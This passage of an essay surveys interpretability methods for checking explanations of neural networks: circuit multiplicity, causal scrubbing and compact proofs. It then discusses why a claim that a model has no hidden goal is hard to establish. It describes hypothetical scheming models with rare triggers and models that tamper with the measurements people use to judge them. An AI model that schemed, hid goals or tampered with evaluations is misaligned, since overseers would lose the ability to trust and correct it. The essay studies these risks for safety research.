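The usual faithfulness test uses only the first column, where all three circuits match the network, so it can't distinguish them. Preferring the smallest circuit makes things worse, because it rules out the correct one and leaves the two wrong ones tied. Changing one part at a time identifies the correct circuit in this case.

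In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass testing in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that gave the right answer every time when run without the rest of the network. They then interpreted each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. Each circuit's activity was consistent with 536 different interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

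They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that respond to interventions as the algorithm's steps would. They tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more interpretations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

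These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons. A circuit that can compute XOR on its own also isn't necessarily what the intact network uses. Language models are so much larger, and trained on such varied text, that the counts may not apply to them. But simplicity didn't single out one explanation even in these tiny networks, and anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large ones should have a reason. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) mentions two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third that found both partly correct but impossible to compare.

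Suppose one worker describes some of the XOR network's neurons by their role in one circuit, and another describes the rest by their role in a different circuit. Both descriptions may pass their tests, but together they may not describe any working algorithm. The organiser can prevent this by assigning everyone the same circuit, but has to choose it on some basis other than the scores, because all 85 circuits scored perfectly.

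This matters more to someone who wants to know how the model will behave in untested situations, because explanations that agree on the test data may disagree there. Someone who only wants to predict or adjust the model's behaviour can use any explanation that works.

### Testing the whole account

If correct pieces don't guarantee a correct explanation, researchers can test the explanation as a whole. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to do this for explanations of neural networks. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the proposed explanation is that part A only checks whether the first number is greater than 3. The check gives the same answer for (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the explanation is right, researchers can replace A's activity on one input with its activity on the other without hurting the network's performance. If another part is irrelevant according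 to the explanation, they can replace its activity with its activity on any other input. Causal scrubbing makes every swap the explanation permits at once and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

Redwood Research tried this on a small network that decides whether the parentheses in a string are balanced. Redwood's explanation had three claims. The first was that three heads pass the important information to the output, with two checking that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has as many opening as closing ones, and the third checking that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The second claim described where the first two heads get their information, and the third described where the remaining head gets it.

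| Claims tested together | Performance that survived |
|---|---|
| First and second | 88% |
| First and third | 84% |
| All three | 72% |

This is a very direct test of combining findings. The two halves lost 12 and 16 points, which add up to the 28 points the full account lost. Each half looks fairly good alone, but an account made of many such claims might preserve very little. The full test mixed activity from up to 51 inputs in a single run, which no worker checking one head would have done.

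The score can also improve simply because an account permits fewer swaps. An account in which everything matters permits none and scores 100%. In another small network, an account of how heads continue a repeated pattern preserved only 35% of the performance. The researchers raised this to 86%, mostly by letting information travel along more paths. The changes may well have made the account more accurate, but each added path also ruled out some swaps.

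In *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, other researchers tested the method on small programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and they tested all 24 possible claims about that order. The method correctly gave lower scores to claims that got more steps wrong. But in other programs, a false claim got a perfect score because the swaps improved some answers and spoiled others, leaving the average unchanged. This happened mainly when the program already made many mistakes. Looking for the most damaging swaps a claim permits, instead of averaging over all of them, would catch these cases.

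Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, who had suggested the relay format to Ought, helped develop the method. He later commented on Redwood Research's post that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to stop working on interpretability a few months later. In his view, nobody has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. He also thought researchers have little incentive to run a test that is tedious to set up and makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that several people had used causal scrubbing successfully on toy models, and that an explanation of how one network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

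Compact proofs set a higher standard. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers use their explanation of a network to write a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Without an explanation, the program could run the network on every possible input. For lists of four numbers between 1 and 100, that means 100 million runs, and each additional number multiplies the work by 100. A good explanation lets the program handle large groups of inputs at once. A bad one can't produce a false guarantee, but either the guaranteed accuracy will be too low to be useful or the calculation will take nearly as long as running every input.

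*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports a trial on one-layer networks that pick the largest number in a list. Better understanding led to shorter proofs, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. Where an explanation describes the network only approximately, the proof has to cover the worst case, in which every error does as much harm as possible. Ten errors of 0.1 in random directions typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for 1.0. The paper suggests estimating the typical case instead, which would make the method more practical but give up the guarantee.

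Both methods also require someone to have already combined the findings into a complete account, and a poor score doesn't show what to change in it.

### What carries over from the human experiments

Workers spent much of each Relay turn catching up, but they would need little time to catch up for a single measurement. A worker who patches one head needs only the prompts, the model and instructions for the patch. Interpreting a result requires more background. To describe head 9.9 correctly, for example, the agent that studied it alone would also have had to learn about the S-inhibition heads.

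Judges mostly agree on measurements but still disagree about what to measure. Two people who run the same code on the same network will get nearly the same number. But *Explanation Multiplicity* cites a survey that found faithfulness scores to be highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant choices about how to remove components. If an organiser makes everyone use one method, they will agree even if the method is wrong.

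Missing evidence that goes unnoticed is as serious here as it was in the film reviews. A circuit without its backup heads can look complete, just as the claim about the banned film did. Interpretability researchers at least have a finite list of components to check, such as the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, but they have no such list of prompts.

An explanation can also resemble an obfuscated argument, but researchers can test it instead of having to find the error by reading the steps. They can scrub the whole explanation and, if it fails, test smaller groups of claims to narrow down where it went wrong. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the search can fail when errors cancel out or appear only in combination.

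Most of this is possible because anyone can settle a disputed step by running another experiment on the network. McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers know every parameter of the network exactly, can read all its internal values at once, and can intervene as often and as quickly as they like. When Haklay and colleagues doubted the published label of head 2.6, they could run the head on more texts, whereas a film-review judge who wondered whether "rich kids" meant teenagers had only the quotation.

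The result did not settle whether the head's name was accurate. Experiments can show what a component did, but people have to decide which description fits. McGrath and colleagues add that a network's parameters have no obvious meaning and that the right unit of analysis is unclear. On balance, a checker can still score a finding about a component far more reliably than Ought's judges could score a step in an argument.

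### Claims that something is absent

The claim "this head copies names" is about one part of the network. Testing the head on a few hundred prompts gives good evidence for the claim, which stays true even if another head also copies names. The claim "this model has no hidden goal" covers every part of the network and every input it might receive, so no single discovery can establish it, though one can refute it.

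Dividing such a claim among workers is risky. If fifty teams each examine a fiftieth of the network and find no hidden goal, all fifty reports may be accurate even though the network has a goal that depends on components in several teams' shares. Self-repair adds another risk, because removing a component that serves the goal may not change the network's behavior if another component takes over.

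Testing the model's behaviour has limits too. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no bad behaviour, one can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. At that rate, a model that answers a billion prompts could still give up to three million bad answers. If the behaviour depends on a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million, 1,000 prompts have only a 0.1% chance of including it.

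Looking inside the network should help, because the components responsible might be visible even when the trigger is absent. But most tests of an explanation also depend on the prompts. Causal scrubbing can only swap activity between inputs in the dataset, so it can't distinguish explanations that differ only on other inputs. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* concludes that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

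A compact proof could in principle support the claim that a network has no hidden goal, because it can cover every input in a defined set. This would require a mathematical definition of a hidden goal, which nobody has, and a method that works on networks far larger than those in the 2024 trial.

### Who combines the findings

In Haklay and colleagues' study of separate components, a single call to Claude was enough to combine the results, because published papers had already supplied the question and the list of components. In an open-ended investigation, whoever combines the findings may discover that two of them conflict, order new experiments, abandon a line of work or realise that the original question was wrong. CrowdIA's workers failed on the terrorist plot partly because nobody could do these things.

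In one sense, integration can be split into short sessions. The agents that Chen and colleagues ran made steady progress this way, with a file of notes carried between sessions. But they received a score after each attempt, and no comparable score shows whether researchers are asking the right questions. A supervisor could approve each session without noticing that the whole series had drifted away from what mattered, so integration is still a long task even when it is spread over many sessions and a file of notes.

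Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why this could be dangerous. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on making the next generation of AI safe. For simplicity, they assume that the agents don't sabotage anything. The agents would still have to do what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples are deciding what a test result implies about a model's real aims, choosing which research directions deserve resources, and combining all the evidence to estimate whether the next model is scheming (covertly pursuing its own objective).

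The last of these can go wrong even if every study is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose the chance of scheming was 50% beforehand, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ to 1, a chance of about 0.1%. But suppose that, after reading them all, there is still a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers reveal nothing. The chance of scheming is then

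$$0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \approx 10\%,$$

a hundred times higher. A checker who reads the papers one at a time would find nothing to correct in any of them.

They give several reasons to expect AI research to make this worse. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as putting the word "scheming" in a test's file name, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

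Bowkis and colleagues think splitting a task can help if people can judge each subtask more reliably than the original task, but they consider how often that is true in alignment research an open question. One subtask might be to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to a model that nobody has tried to misalign. Experts may disagree about that as much as about the overall question. Existing methods such as debate also have no satisfactory way to combine probabilities that depend on one another. Asking an agent to pick out a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but the whole result would then depend on the agent's choice.

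Their most interesting suggestion is to have an agent produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found. Another agent would try to predict the original research's conclusions from the new studies alone, and the first agent would be scored on how well the predictions matched. This would turn part of integration into a checkable task. But it wouldn't catch a mistake shared by all the original papers, because new studies that captured the research well would reproduce it.

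The paper argues that safety assessments could fail this way but doesn't report a case in which one did. Much of the argument's force comes from the risk that a dangerous model, released because of a mistaken assessment, could do damage before anyone noticed the mistake. By contrast, physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, and the error did little harm before later experiments and theory corrected it. Testing a local claim about a circuit in interpretability is more like physics, since the next experiment can expose an error without anyone being hurt, but a claim that a model has no hidden goal is much closer to the case that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

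### Why scored tasks are still worth having

Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason to give agents tasks with scores. Whether a method works is then determined by a benchmark, not by a reviewer who could be persuaded by a wrong report. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people then refine what the agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150, so even a modest success rate would make the search worthwhile.

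Their results suggest that agents can safely be left to choose a direction once the score is fixed. In 30 runs the agents started from a human researcher's idea, and in 30 others they chose their own. The two groups did about equally well. But the choice of benchmarks mattered a lot. When agents worked on a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. People had therefore done much of the difficult judging before any agent started, when they selected and validated the benchmarks. Another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), adds that the benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in use, and that people have to revise them as models improve.

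In interpretability, scores are most useful for ruling out wrong claims. Many different explanations can pass the same faithfulness test, but failing it is good evidence against an explanation, and the test is quick and easy to run. Agents could propose thousands of descriptions and discard those that don't predict new measurements, leaving people with a much shorter list to consider.

Shlegeris recommends scoring the practical result instead of the explanation. He thinks researchers who use a model's internals should show that this helps with a task such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to judge it. This tests the whole investigation, including the integration, without anyone having to decide which of several explanations is true. But the experimenters need to know the right answer, so they would usually have to create the tampering themselves. Bowkis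 and colleagues expect experts to misjudge, among other things, how far success on these planted cases carries over to a model that nobody has altered.
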